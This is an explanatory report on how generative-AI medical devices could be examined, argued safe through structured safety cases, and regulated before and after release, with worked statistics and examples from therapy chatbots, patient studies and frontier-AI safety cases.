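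### The case for examining devices like doctors

FDA cites proposals by Patel and Blumenthal and by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel to license medical AI, along with related work by Freyer and colleagues. The licensing proposals borrow medicine's sequence of training, a licensing exam, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. According to Eglovitch, FDA notes that two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation.

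Society accepts new doctors even though medical schools have not tested them on every patient they might meet. It does not rely on the exam alone, since supervisors watch new doctors at work and can catch weaknesses that the examiners missed. Examiners can also concentrate on rare emergencies. If one question in 500 to a health chatbot concerns an emergency, a random sample of 2,800 conversations would contain about six emergencies, while examiners could write 300 emergency questions.

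An exam can support a conclusion about untested cases only if test-takers who have the skills it tests also tend to have the skills it leaves out. Many human skills are related in this way. For example, a student who can calculate one child's dose from the child's weight can almost certainly do it for another child. But Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978), in *Medical Problem Solving*, found that a doctor's performance on one case was a poor predictor of the same doctor's performance on another. This is a reason for practical exams to include many short cases. If scores on any two cases correlate at 0.2, an exam needs 16 cases for its total score to have a reliability of 0.8.

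*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) looks for patterns in the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three broad abilities (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained much of the difference between models. So a model that outperforms others on some tasks will probably outperform them on related ones. This helps a buyer rank models, but it does not show that a high-scoring model has no dangerous gaps.

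A model can have one skill but lack another that a person would learn along with it. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused almost every plain out-of-scope question but little more than a third of the disguised ones. A receptionist who understood the limits of the job would not do so much worse on the disguised questions. That model is old, but even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* were less reliable when they had to be consistently right on closely related prompts.

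Evaluators could test the assumption by giving many devices all ten parts of the exam and checking whether each device's scores on any nine parts predict its score on the remaining one. If the predictions failed for emergencies, evaluators would have to test emergencies directly, however well a device did on the other parts. Until someone runs this test for medical devices, a pass is good evidence about the tasks in the exam and close variations on them, and weaker evidence about anything else.

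A device also needs a stricter exam than a doctor because its blind spots affect patients in every hospital that installs it. A doctor's blind spots affect only that doctor's patients, and colleagues with different training may notice them.

### Limbic's therapy agent

A study of an AI therapist is one of the clearest public examples of this kind of exam. Limbic, a mental-health company, wraps a general-purpose model in what it calls a cognitive layer. The layer screens each message for risk, passes at-risk users to a person, infers the user's state of mind and builds a tightly constrained prompt. It then checks that the model's draft reply is safe and follows instructions.

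Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, randomly assigned 227 people to a live session with a licensed therapist, a language model alone (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), or the same model inside Limbic's cognitive layer. The participants had concerns such as low mood or worry, and none reported a risk of self-harm.

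Twenty-two clinicians trained in cognitive behavioural therapy then rated anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, on which supervisors score each of a therapist's skills from 0 to 6. The bare models averaged 3.2 and the wrapped models 4.5, according to Giese. A common pass mark for human therapists is 40 points over 11 skills, or about 3.6 per skill. The wrapped models also outscored the human therapists, and about three-quarters of their sessions scored above a level that only the top tenth of human-led sessions reached.

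These results strongly support FDA's rule that evaluators should test the deployed product. The same foundation models scored above or below that pass mark depending on the software around them, so a score for the model alone would have been a poor guide to the finished product's performance.

The four models varied in quality on their own but scored similarly inside the layer. The study is too small to establish the conclusion in the company's summary that the layer worked equally well with all of them. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each model had only about 19 sessions inside the layer. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, comparing two models with 19 sessions each would miss a real difference of half a point about two times in three.

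#### What the ratings leave out

Each participant had one session, so the study could not show whether anyone recovered. For human therapists, ratings of this kind are a weak guide to recovery. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between rated competence and patients' outcomes. The participants in Limbic's study rated the AI and the human therapists about equally, even though the clinicians saw an advantage in the transcripts.

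Limbic's researchers co-wrote the paper, and the company has a product to sell. Random assignment and blind rating protect against some of the bias this could cause, but they don't stop researchers from choosing a measure that favors the product. A model that follows a therapy manual closely may do especially well on a scale that rewards structure.

The study was also too small to rule out rare dangers. Even if none of the roughly 76 sessions with wrapped models contained harmful advice, the true rate could be as high as 3.9% of sessions.

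#### Tests of the components

Limbic also tested parts of the layer separately. Most of the scores are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

| Component | Examples in the dataset | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a risk of suicide or abuse of others | 2,626 | 0.69 |
| Identifies 18 sensitive topics | 284 | 0.63 |
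| Detects manipulation or off-topic messages | 546 | 0.84 |
| Infers the user's thoughts, behaviour and emotions | 11,371 | 0.78 |
| Checks replies for harm or breaches of device rules | 1,400 | 0.73 |
| Predicts whether a reply keeps the user in treatment | 26,000 | 0.59 |
| Predicts whether a reply leads to above-average improvement | 3,400 | 0.61 |

A risk detector with an F1 of 0.69 could catch 93% of dangerous messages but be right in only 55% of its flags, which would waste clinicians' time. A detector with the same score could instead be right in 93% of its flags but miss 45% of dangerous messages, which could lead to deaths. The maker therefore needs to publish sensitivity and precision separately. Giese also notes that the dataset sizes appear to include examples used for tuning. Even with those included, the sensitive-topic detector had only about 16 examples per topic.

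The risk detector matters because Limbic now offers a telephone therapy service called Unpacked to Americans on Medicare who have depression. The service is part of an FDA pilot and does not yet have FDA authorisation. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, and people with suicidal thoughts may not enrol. Giese places the product among those with limited consequences, partly because of such exclusions. That seems optimistic, since a person who enrols without suicidal thoughts can develop them during treatment. The patient's safety then depends on the risk detector and on how quickly a clinician responds to an alert. The trial used volunteers and did not test either of these with a suicidal patient.

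#### Conversations outside the trial

Limbic then analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 people who used its app, mostly in North America. The company built an LLM evaluator to rate the conversations and checked it against the clinicians' ratings from the trial and another 128 expert-scored transcripts. The evaluator could rate far more conversations than clinicians could have, but an evaluator built by the device's maker would not meet the independence condition that FDA is considering.

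Rollwage and colleagues report a 52% recovery rate among people with the most exposure to the layer, compared with 33% among those with less. Nobody assigned people to different amounts of exposure, so more motivated users may have both completed more structured exercises and recovered more often. The patients in Britain's health service were also receiving human therapy. The difference is a good reason to run a randomised trial of recovery, but it does not show that the layer caused the higher recovery rate.

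### When patients use a capable model

A larger randomised study from Oxford shows how much a model's competence can differ from its users' results. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

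| | Relevant condition named | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not follow a correct suggestion from the model. A test of the models' medical knowledge could not reveal either problem.

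The models' own results are also evidence against inferring one skill from another. The models almost always named a relevant condition, but chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time. An examiner who tested only diagnosis would have greatly overestimated their competence.

The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) all date from 2024, so the percentages are poor predictions for products in late 2026. Newer models may produce better questions and clearer explanations of urgency. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pain may describe it differently. But the main finding is about the testing method, and newer models do not make it safe to test without users.

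The researchers also tried simulated patients, but conversations with them did not predict the failures of real people. The FDA is considering "virtual patient avatars" for benchmarking. These could help makers find faults cheaply, but a maker of a product for patients would still need to test it with people who have no medical training.

Limbic's study did include such people, but the clinicians rated the conversation, not what the participants did afterwards. Users can misunderstand excellent advice, so for a product that tells patients whether to seek care, the patient's decision is the more relevant test. FDA's suggestion that evaluators might assess a clinician and a device as a team should extend to patients and devices.

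### Where the pass marks would come from

Some commenters on FDA's paper object to certifying general competence at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks for tests of specific tasks under defined conditions of use and warns against implying that a system has human-like competence. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the Chamber's list of tasks includes gathering information and recognising when to escalate, which are two of FDA's ten elements. But the Chamber is right that how a test is described matters, because a patient who hears that a device has passed a doctors' exam may trust it with questions that the exam didn't cover.

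*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want a device's developer, not the clinician, to be responsible for its safety and performance. Licensing works partly because a doctor can lose the licence, and a device cannot be held responsible in that way. The analogy also raises a question of jurisdiction, since American states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes lawyers' doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

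Lenz considers FDA's proposed methods of clinical confirmation reasonable, with precedents in other kinds of device. But without the design requirements that Lenz found missing from FDA's paper, a maker has nothing to derive its pass marks from. A score of 90% for recognising emergencies is hard to interpret until someone works out how many missed emergencies it would allow.

One way to set a limit on errors is to start from the harm they would cause. Suppose a chatbot will have 10,000 conversations a year about chest pain, 500 of them with people who need emergency care. If the maker and its clinical advisers decide that more than ten missed emergencies a year would be unacceptable, the chatbot may miss at most 2% of them. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, it would have to recognise all of 149 randomly chosen emergencies.

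The maker would also need a limit on needless alarms, as the billing service did on needless referrals. A limit of 10% would allow 950 needless visits a year among the other 9,500 people. Both limits apply to what patients do after the conversation. If one patient in ten ignores correct advice to call an ambulance, the device will not meet the first limit even if it recognises every emergency.

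## Safety cases as structured arguments

A limit on missed emergencies addresses one way a chatbot can harm patients. The chatbot's maker also has to consider wrong doses, questions outside the product's scope, errors that staff fail to catch, and updates that change how the product behaves. The maker has to show that the evidence on all of these risks is good enough. A safety case sets out the maker's reasoning so that others can check it.

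### Origins in hazardous industries

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation. This became law in 1992. Railway companies had a similar duty from 1994, as the government privatised British Rail. The Ministry of Defence also requires safety cases for military equipment.

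Safety-case regimes set a goal and let the operator choose how to meet it. For example, the operator has to show that the crew could survive a fire and escape, whereas under a prescriptive rule an inspector might check that a fire wall is as thick as the rule requires. This approach suits new technology that has no detailed rules yet, but it works only if the reviewer is skilled enough to find flaws in the operator's reasoning.

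At first, operators did not have to explain how their evidence fitted together. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the requirement for an explicit argument to the 1970s. In the 1990s, engineers began to organise the argument around claims and evidence, and developed the diagrams that many safety cases still use.

### Claims, arguments and defeaters

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a language model to draft replies to patients' questions about their medicines, and a pharmacist checks each draft before sending it. The top claim might be that the service is acceptably safe for the hospital's adult outpatients. The context specifies what the claim covers, including the deployed configuration and the acceptable level of risk. The pharmacy divides the top claim into sub-claims, such as a limit on harmful drafts, and supports each with evidence. The argument explains why the sub-claims,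 if true, are enough to establish the top claim.

One step in that argument leads from a test result to the limit on harmful drafts. It needs three sub-claims: that the graders judged the drafts correctly, that the testers followed a sound procedure, and that they tested the configuration patients will use. Bloomfield and Rushby give nearly the same three for an ordinary software test, and add a side claim that nothing else could invalidate the test. The three sub-claims alone make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it. The side claim fills that gap with an explicit statement that somebody has to defend.

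A defeater is a reason a step in the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim, as when the pharmacy has checked its LLM judge only on the previous model's drafts. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a draft that tells a patient to double a dose of warfarin.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim, and every claim above it, as unsupported until the claim's author has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. An open question about the judge would therefore leave the pharmacy's top claim unsupported, however well the other tests went. This rule stops a team from letting nine good results outweigh one serious doubt, but someone still has to decide which doubts are credible. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for dismissing a defeater so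 that reviewers can check that decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. A service that writes one harmful draft in 1,000 would produce ten harmless test drafts 99% of the time, and a service that writes one in 100 would do so 90% of the time. The difference between the two probabilities, divided by their sum, is only 0.05, so the test hardly distinguishes the services. With 1,000 harmless drafts, the probabilities are 37% and 0.004%, and the ratio is almost 1. For most evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to numbers.

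### Clinical safety cases in the NHS

In England, two standards apply this approach to health software. DCB0129 covers makers, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use their products. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional. The hazard log lists each hazard, its possible effect on patients, the controls and the remaining risk.

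NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* defines a clinical safety case as an argument that a system is "safe for release". A maker can argue for release without knowing how busy a particular surgery is, so the surgery needs its own case. Suppose a scribe, which drafts notes from a recorded consultation, leaves out a penicillin allergy. The maker's hazard log may list the doctor's review of the note as a control, and the surgery then has to give doctors time for that review. NHS guidance says organisations may ask for the maker's safety case, which should identify any controls the maker has transferred to them.

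NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies both standards to scribes built on language models. It advises hospitals to ask suppliers for rates of errors and omissions, have users approve every output, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The errors it describes include recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, and it lists overreliance by users as a risk. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete, so the hospital has to judge the safety case itself.

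Outsiders may have to ask to see a safety case. Accurx, which sells a scribe, provides its DCB0129 documents on request. TORTUS has published part of its reasoning. The company used principles from DCB0129 to score the errors in its study of GPT-4's notes, and assumed as a worst case that the clinician neither reviewed nor corrected the note. This assumption is sensible because it keeps the maker from taking credit for a check it does not control. But TORTUS also describes errors as "exceedingly rare", which fits the results of the study's best prompts much better than its overall error rates.

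The current versions of both standards date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. All 11 focus groups in NHS England's 2025 *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* identified AI governance as a gap. Since July 2025, the law has required health bodies to comply with new information standards rather than only have regard to them, and since February 2026 this duty can extend to IT suppliers. Health bodies need only have regard to the 2018 versions until NHS England revises them.

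A public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to the online entry for NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). In an optional section, the questionnaire asked whether the implementation guidance should cover AI. NHS England expects changes to the requirements to come mainly from answers to a different section, so the revised standards might address AI only in their guidance.

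### A short case for the medicines service

The pharmacy's top claim could rest on the five sub-claims below.

| Sub-claim | What statistics can support | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| At most one in 1,000 drafts is harmful | The upper bound from an acceptance test | What counts as harmful, and whether future questions will resemble the sample |
| The model answers at most 1% of out-of-scope questions | The upper bound from a test on such questions | Where the scope ends, and which questions to try |
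| Pharmacists catch at least 90% of harmful drafts | The share they catch in a trial | Whether they will be as alert on an ordinary Friday |
| Monitoring reveals a sharp rise in harmful drafts within a month | The chance that an audit will include a harmful draft | Whether graders will recognise it and managers will act |
| The service cannot cause serious harm in any other way | Very little | Almost everything |

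The monitoring claim needs a definition of "sharp". If the pharmacy audits 300 random drafts a month and the rate of harmful drafts rises from 0.1% to 1%, the audit has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful draft. If the rate rises only to 0.3%, the chance is 59%. If the rate stays at 0.1%, the chance is still 26%, so a single harmful draft is a reason to investigate but only weak evidence of a change.

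The last sub-claim is the side claim that makes the list complete. A correct reply can still hurt someone if it goes to the wrong patient or sits unread over a weekend. No sample of drafts would reveal such hazards, so staff find them by working through the service step by step and asking what could go wrong.

The pharmacy could also argue by comparison, a type of argument classified in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). It would have to show that the service is no more dangerous than having pharmacists write replies unaided.

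### Safeguards that fail together

If one draft in 1,000 is harmful and pharmacists miss one harmful draft in ten, multiplying the two rates gives one harmful reply in 10,000. This estimate is correct only if pharmacists are no more likely to miss an error on the questions the model gets wrong, but both may struggle with the same hard questions.

| Kind of question | Share of questions | Harmful drafts | Harmful drafts that pharmacists miss | Harmful replies sent |
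|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.0025% |
| Hard | 10% | 0.55% | 55% | 0.3025% |
| Average over questions | | 0.1% | 10% | 0.0325% |

The true rate of harmful replies in this example is more than three times the 0.01% that multiplication gives. If *f*(*d*) is the model's failure rate on questions of kind *d*, and *m*(*d*) is the share of harmful drafts of that kind that pharmacists miss, the rate at which both fail is

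average of *f*(*d*) × *m*(*d*) = average *f* × average *m* + Cov(*f*, *m*)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high on the same questions. Here it is 0.0225%, more than twice the product of the averages.

Multiplication would work if the pharmacy used the miss rate among the harmful drafts that the model actually writes, which is 0.0325/0.1, or 32.5%. A trial that planted errors evenly across all kinds of question would give a misleading rate of 10%, so the pharmacy should test its staff on the model's own mistakes. Zhao gives a reason to expect this problem, citing a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions. Without evidence about how the failures overlap, the pharmacy can claim only that at most 0.1% of replies are harmful, which is the rate of harmful drafts.

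Alternatively, the pharmacy could test the model and the pharmacists together and count the harmful replies that reach patients. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* calls this the black-box approach. The result includes any overlap, but supporting a limit of one in 10,000 would take almost 30,000 replies with no failures.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

To avoid such large tests, a maker may want credit for other evidence, such as careful design. Bayesian inference can include that evidence in a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and then update the prior with the test results. But few people have justified beliefs about every possible rate, so an assessor may pick a prior for convenience. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on that choice.

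Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to driverless cars, the assessor mainly has to state a probability *q* that the failure rate is at most some low level *e*. The method then finds the prior that fits this belief and gives the least confidence in the claim. For a claim that the failure rate is at most *p*, where *p* is higher than *e*, and a test of *n* trials without a failure, it works as follows:

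1. The belief puts probability *q* somewhere between zero and *e*. The worst place is exactly at *e*, because a system with that failure rate is less likely to pass a clean test than a better one.
2. The remaining 1 − *q* lies above *e*. The worst place is just above *p*, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as it can be.
3. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by its chance of producing *n* clean trials, which is (1 − *e*)ⁿ for the first and practically (1 − *p*)ⁿ for the second.

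The worst-case confidence that the claim is true is therefore

*q*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*q*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose the pharmacy is 90% confident that at most one draft in 10,000 is harmful, then grades 1,000 drafts and finds none harmful. The formula gives 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or about 96% confidence that at most one in 1,000 is harmful. The result depends heavily on *q*.

| Prior confidence *q* | Confidence after 1,000 clean drafts | Clean drafts needed for 95% |
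|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 830 |
| 70% | 85% | 2,329 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |

The standard zero-failure test needs 2,995 drafts without a failure for the same limit, so the prior reduces the testing needed only if it is strong. The standard test's confidence level caps how often a service that misses the limit would pass, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that this service meets the limit.

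A single failure can destroy the advantage, and language models fail often enough in tests for this to matter. If the assessor thinks the true rate could be as low as one in a million, one harmful draft among the 1,000 cuts the worst-case confidence from 96% to about 2%. A nearly perfect service would hardly ever produce a harmful draft, so seeing one is strong evidence against the belief that the service is nearly perfect. In one of the driverless-car examples, Zhao and colleagues found that supporting a claim about fatal accidents after one death would take 243 million miles by the standard method and 3.88 billion by theirs.

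The calculation is also conservative only for the claim it was designed for. A patient group might ask how likely it is that none of the next 1,000 drafts will be harmful. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a formula for such questions in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a different prior, their formula gives a worst-case answer of 88% after the clean test. They add that small correlations between trials can have a large effect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, build doubt about independence into the calculation.

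#### What could justify the prior

To set *q* by testing alone, the pharmacy would need about 23,000 clean drafts to reach 90% confidence, in the standard sense, in a limit of one in 10,000, and it could not count the same drafts again as its *n* trials. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor instead use the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that later proved as good as their makers had hoped. A language-model service has few such predecessors with long records, and its supplier may replace the model within months.

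Simple components offer a better basis for high prior confidence. The pharmacy could use ordinary code to block any draft that states a dose above the maximum in its drug database. Engineers can check such code thoroughly, so high confidence in it may be reasonable. But that confidence covers only the errors the code can recognise, and a draft that fails to mention a dangerous interaction would still pass. For harmful drafts of every kind, a 90% prior that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 looks hard to defend for any current language model, and a maker whose honest prior was 50% would do better with the standard test.

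An update weakens the prior further. Suppose the supplier changes the model after the 1,000 clean drafts, and the pharmacy is 80% confident that the new version is no worse. The method of Zhao and colleagues then gives a worst-case confidence of only 73% in the new version, and the pharmacy would need about 2,200 more clean drafts to reach 95%. It would need only 830 if its original 90% prior for the old model also applied to the new version. The old test still provides some evidence about the new version.

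### Inability arguments for frontier AI

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have borrowed the safety case to address much larger harms. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists sixteen arguments they could use and rates each for practicality, strength and how well it would work for very powerful systems. None receives the top rating on all three. The simplest is the inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that a model cannot cause the harm even if someone wants it to.

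Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give a template for computer attacks:

1. The developer identifies risk models, which describe how someone could use the AI to cause harm. For example, a criminal with little training might use it to break into a company's network.
2. It chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the harm, such as taking over a simulated network.
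3. It decides how to run the tests, including the tools and help that the model receives.
4. It argues from the model's failures on those tasks that the model could not do the real thing.

Each step has possible defeaters. The list of risk models may be incomplete, the simulated network may be harder to break into than a real one, or the testers may not have drawn out the model's best performance. Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in the template itself. It links evidence directly to a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

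Chance is another problem, because an attacker needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten test runs in a row. Someone who made 50 attempts with the same model would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Even a sound inability argument expires as models improve. Suppose a developer releases a model because it failed every attempt to take over a simulated company network. If the next model succeeds, the developer cannot use the same argument for it. The argument for the old model can also expire if someone finds instructions or tools that let that model succeed where it failed in the tests.

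The new model's success on the simulated network would rebut any inability argument that used the network as a proxy task. The developer would then have to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, which requires evidence about how often they fail and whether they fail together. If the network had no active defenders, however, the model's success would not show that it could defeat an alert security team.

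Feakins and colleagues object that developers write these cases after building a model, to justify releasing it. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because test flights have not crashed. A safety case begun before training could state in advance which result would end the inability argument and what the developer would do next.

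### Paper safety and confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a careful safety case could have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. Instead, the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards open, and the case became a paperwork exercise, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety".

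The same mistake is easy to make with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who sets *q* at 95% or more can claim 95% confidence without any testing, which is roughly how the Nimrod team reasoned. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety-case format itself encourages errors, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complained that hardly anyone had evaluated whether safety cases work better than other methods.

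Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They consider external reviewers a good defence, but note that reviewers usually arrive late in the work. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires authors to look for defeaters at every step. It also suggests a countercase, a full safety case for the opposite of the top claim. This answers much of Leveson's objection if the people who write the countercase are allowed to overturn the original case. If the same team writes both under the same deadline, the countercase can become a formality too. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores using language models to suggest defeaters, which could help a small team, although a model may overlook the same problems as a product built on it.

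A countercase for the medicines service could start by claiming that the service will send patients harmful replies every year. If the pharmacy sends 100,000 replies a year, about 33 will be harmful at the rate in the table above. The pharmacy would have to either show that those errors are minor enough to accept or change the service.

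## How much uncertainty regulators accept before and after release

When the pharmacy decides whether it can accept about 33 harmful replies a year, it is judging residual risk, the risk of harm that remains after the maker has applied every safeguard. It also faces residual uncertainty, which is what nobody yet knows about a product's benefits and risks when a regulator or buyer accepts it, such as whether the true number of harmful replies is 33 or 300.

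Suppose one service failed severely in 100 of 10,000 test conversations, and another had no severe failures in 50. The first service's failure rate is about 1%, almost certainly between 0.8% and 1.2%. The second's could be close to zero or as high as 5.8%, so only a buyer of the first knows roughly how much harm to plan for. More testing would reduce the uncertainty about the second service but would not itself prevent any errors. A new filter might prevent errors, but it would add uncertainty until someone tested it.

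### How each regime decides what is enough

| Regime | What the maker or operator has to show | Where a number exists |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | Probable benefits outweigh probable risks | Only in the goals of each study |
| ISO 14971 | Remaining risks meet criteria set beforehand | Only if the maker's own criteria include one |
| UK workplace safety law | Further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth | Guideline limits on the yearly risk of death |
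| EU AI Act | Remaining risk is acceptable and accuracy is declared | The maker's declared accuracy, with no legal minimum |

FDA's guidance on benefit-risk decisions lists factors such as how large and likely the benefit is, how severe and frequent the harms are, what other treatments exist and how much risk patients will accept, but it gives no weights for combining them. Separate guidance from 2019 explains when FDA may accept more uncertainty, for example when patients have few alternatives, when a disease is too rare for a large trial, or when data collected after release could settle the question. The IDx-DR trial had numerical goals and a 2.5% error rate, but those applied only to that device.

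ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The manufacturer then estimates the probability and severity of each harm and tries to reduce the risk, first through safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through warnings and training. If a risk still fails the criteria and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. The manufacturer then judges all the remaining risks together. Two manufacturers of identical insulin chatbots could set risk limits that differ tenfold and both follow the standard, so a reviewer has to examine the limits as well as the results.

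British workplace safety law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, added numerical guidelines in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the employer must keep looking for reasonable precautions.

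The pharmacy could try to apply these guidelines, although they were not written for chatbots. Suppose a patient asks 20 questions a year, 0.0325% of replies are harmful, and one harmful reply in 500 is fatal. The patient's yearly risk of death from the service is then 20 × 0.000325 / 500, or 13 in a million, which falls in the middle band. The pharmacy can count questions and test for harmful replies, but it has little evidence about what fraction of harmful replies are fatal, and the estimated risk is proportional to its guess at that fraction.

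The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". Medical devices that need an outside assessment count as high-risk. Makers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The stated accuracy is close to a performance claim, and a hospital could check it, but the Act does not require a confidence bound.

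Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU device law already applies to those devices and has its own benefit-risk test.

### What scale changes

A failure rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 failures in ten million uses. The benefits also grow with use, so a regulator who compares the average user's benefit with the average user's risk will reach the same conclusion for a small clinic and a national service.

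How often a product is used affects which precautions are reasonable. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million a year and halves a failure rate of 0.1%. At 10,000 uses a year, it prevents five failures, at a cost of £200,000 for each one prevented. At ten million uses, it prevents 5,000, at £200 each. A small maker might reasonably leave the safeguard out, but a large one would struggle to justify doing so.

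The same uncertainty about a failure rate also matters more when a system is used more often. A test of 2,995 demands with no failures supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. Under that limit, a clinic with 1,000 uses a year would average at most one failure a year, while a service with ten million uses a year could have anywhere from almost none to 10,000.

The British guidelines are poorly suited to small risks spread across many people. If ten million people each face a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, about ten will die each year, although each person's risk is broadly acceptable under the guidelines. The Health and Safety Executive has a separate guideline for single accidents that kill 50 or more people, but ten deaths in ten towns from the same bad advice would not count as one accident.

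### Trading evidence before release for monitoring after it

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely after release. Covington reads this as a sign that the agency may be open to postponing some assurance work until after release.

Innolitics, a consultancy, argues for accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. A premarket study examines one version of a model with one group of people, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has no sales yet. Monitoring covers the version patients are using and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics has proposed splitting the evidence burden 90/10 between the two periods, though it sells services to companies that would gain from a lighter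 premarket burden. Its point about testing a single version is still a good one, because a foundation model can change between the study and the launch.

Lenz points out that FDA has suggested something similar before. Under its benefit-risk guidance, postmarket data might support authorisation when questions about effectiveness remain. In Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this, although American law has required FDA since 1997 to consider whether postmarket controls could reduce the effectiveness data it needs before approval. Lenz adds that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

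The new question is broader than the old ones because a benefit-risk profile includes safety as well as effectiveness. If a product turns out not to work, patients have lost time and money and may have missed a better treatment. Monitoring can also show that a product is dangerous, but it does so partly by recording injuries to patients.

The number of people harmed before the maker acts is roughly the number of uses per month, times the rate of harmful failures, times the months it takes to notice and stop them. A service with 100,000 conversations a month and a harmful-failure rate of 1% would cause 3,000 harmful failures in three months. If the maker limited it to 2,000 conversations a month at first, it would cause 60 in the same period. Accepting more uncertainty is therefore much easier to defend when a maker releases the product in stages and expands only after each stage goes well.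 Staging doesn't help with failures that nobody notices, such as when the product wrongly reassures a patient who never tells the maker what happened.

### The TEMPO pilot

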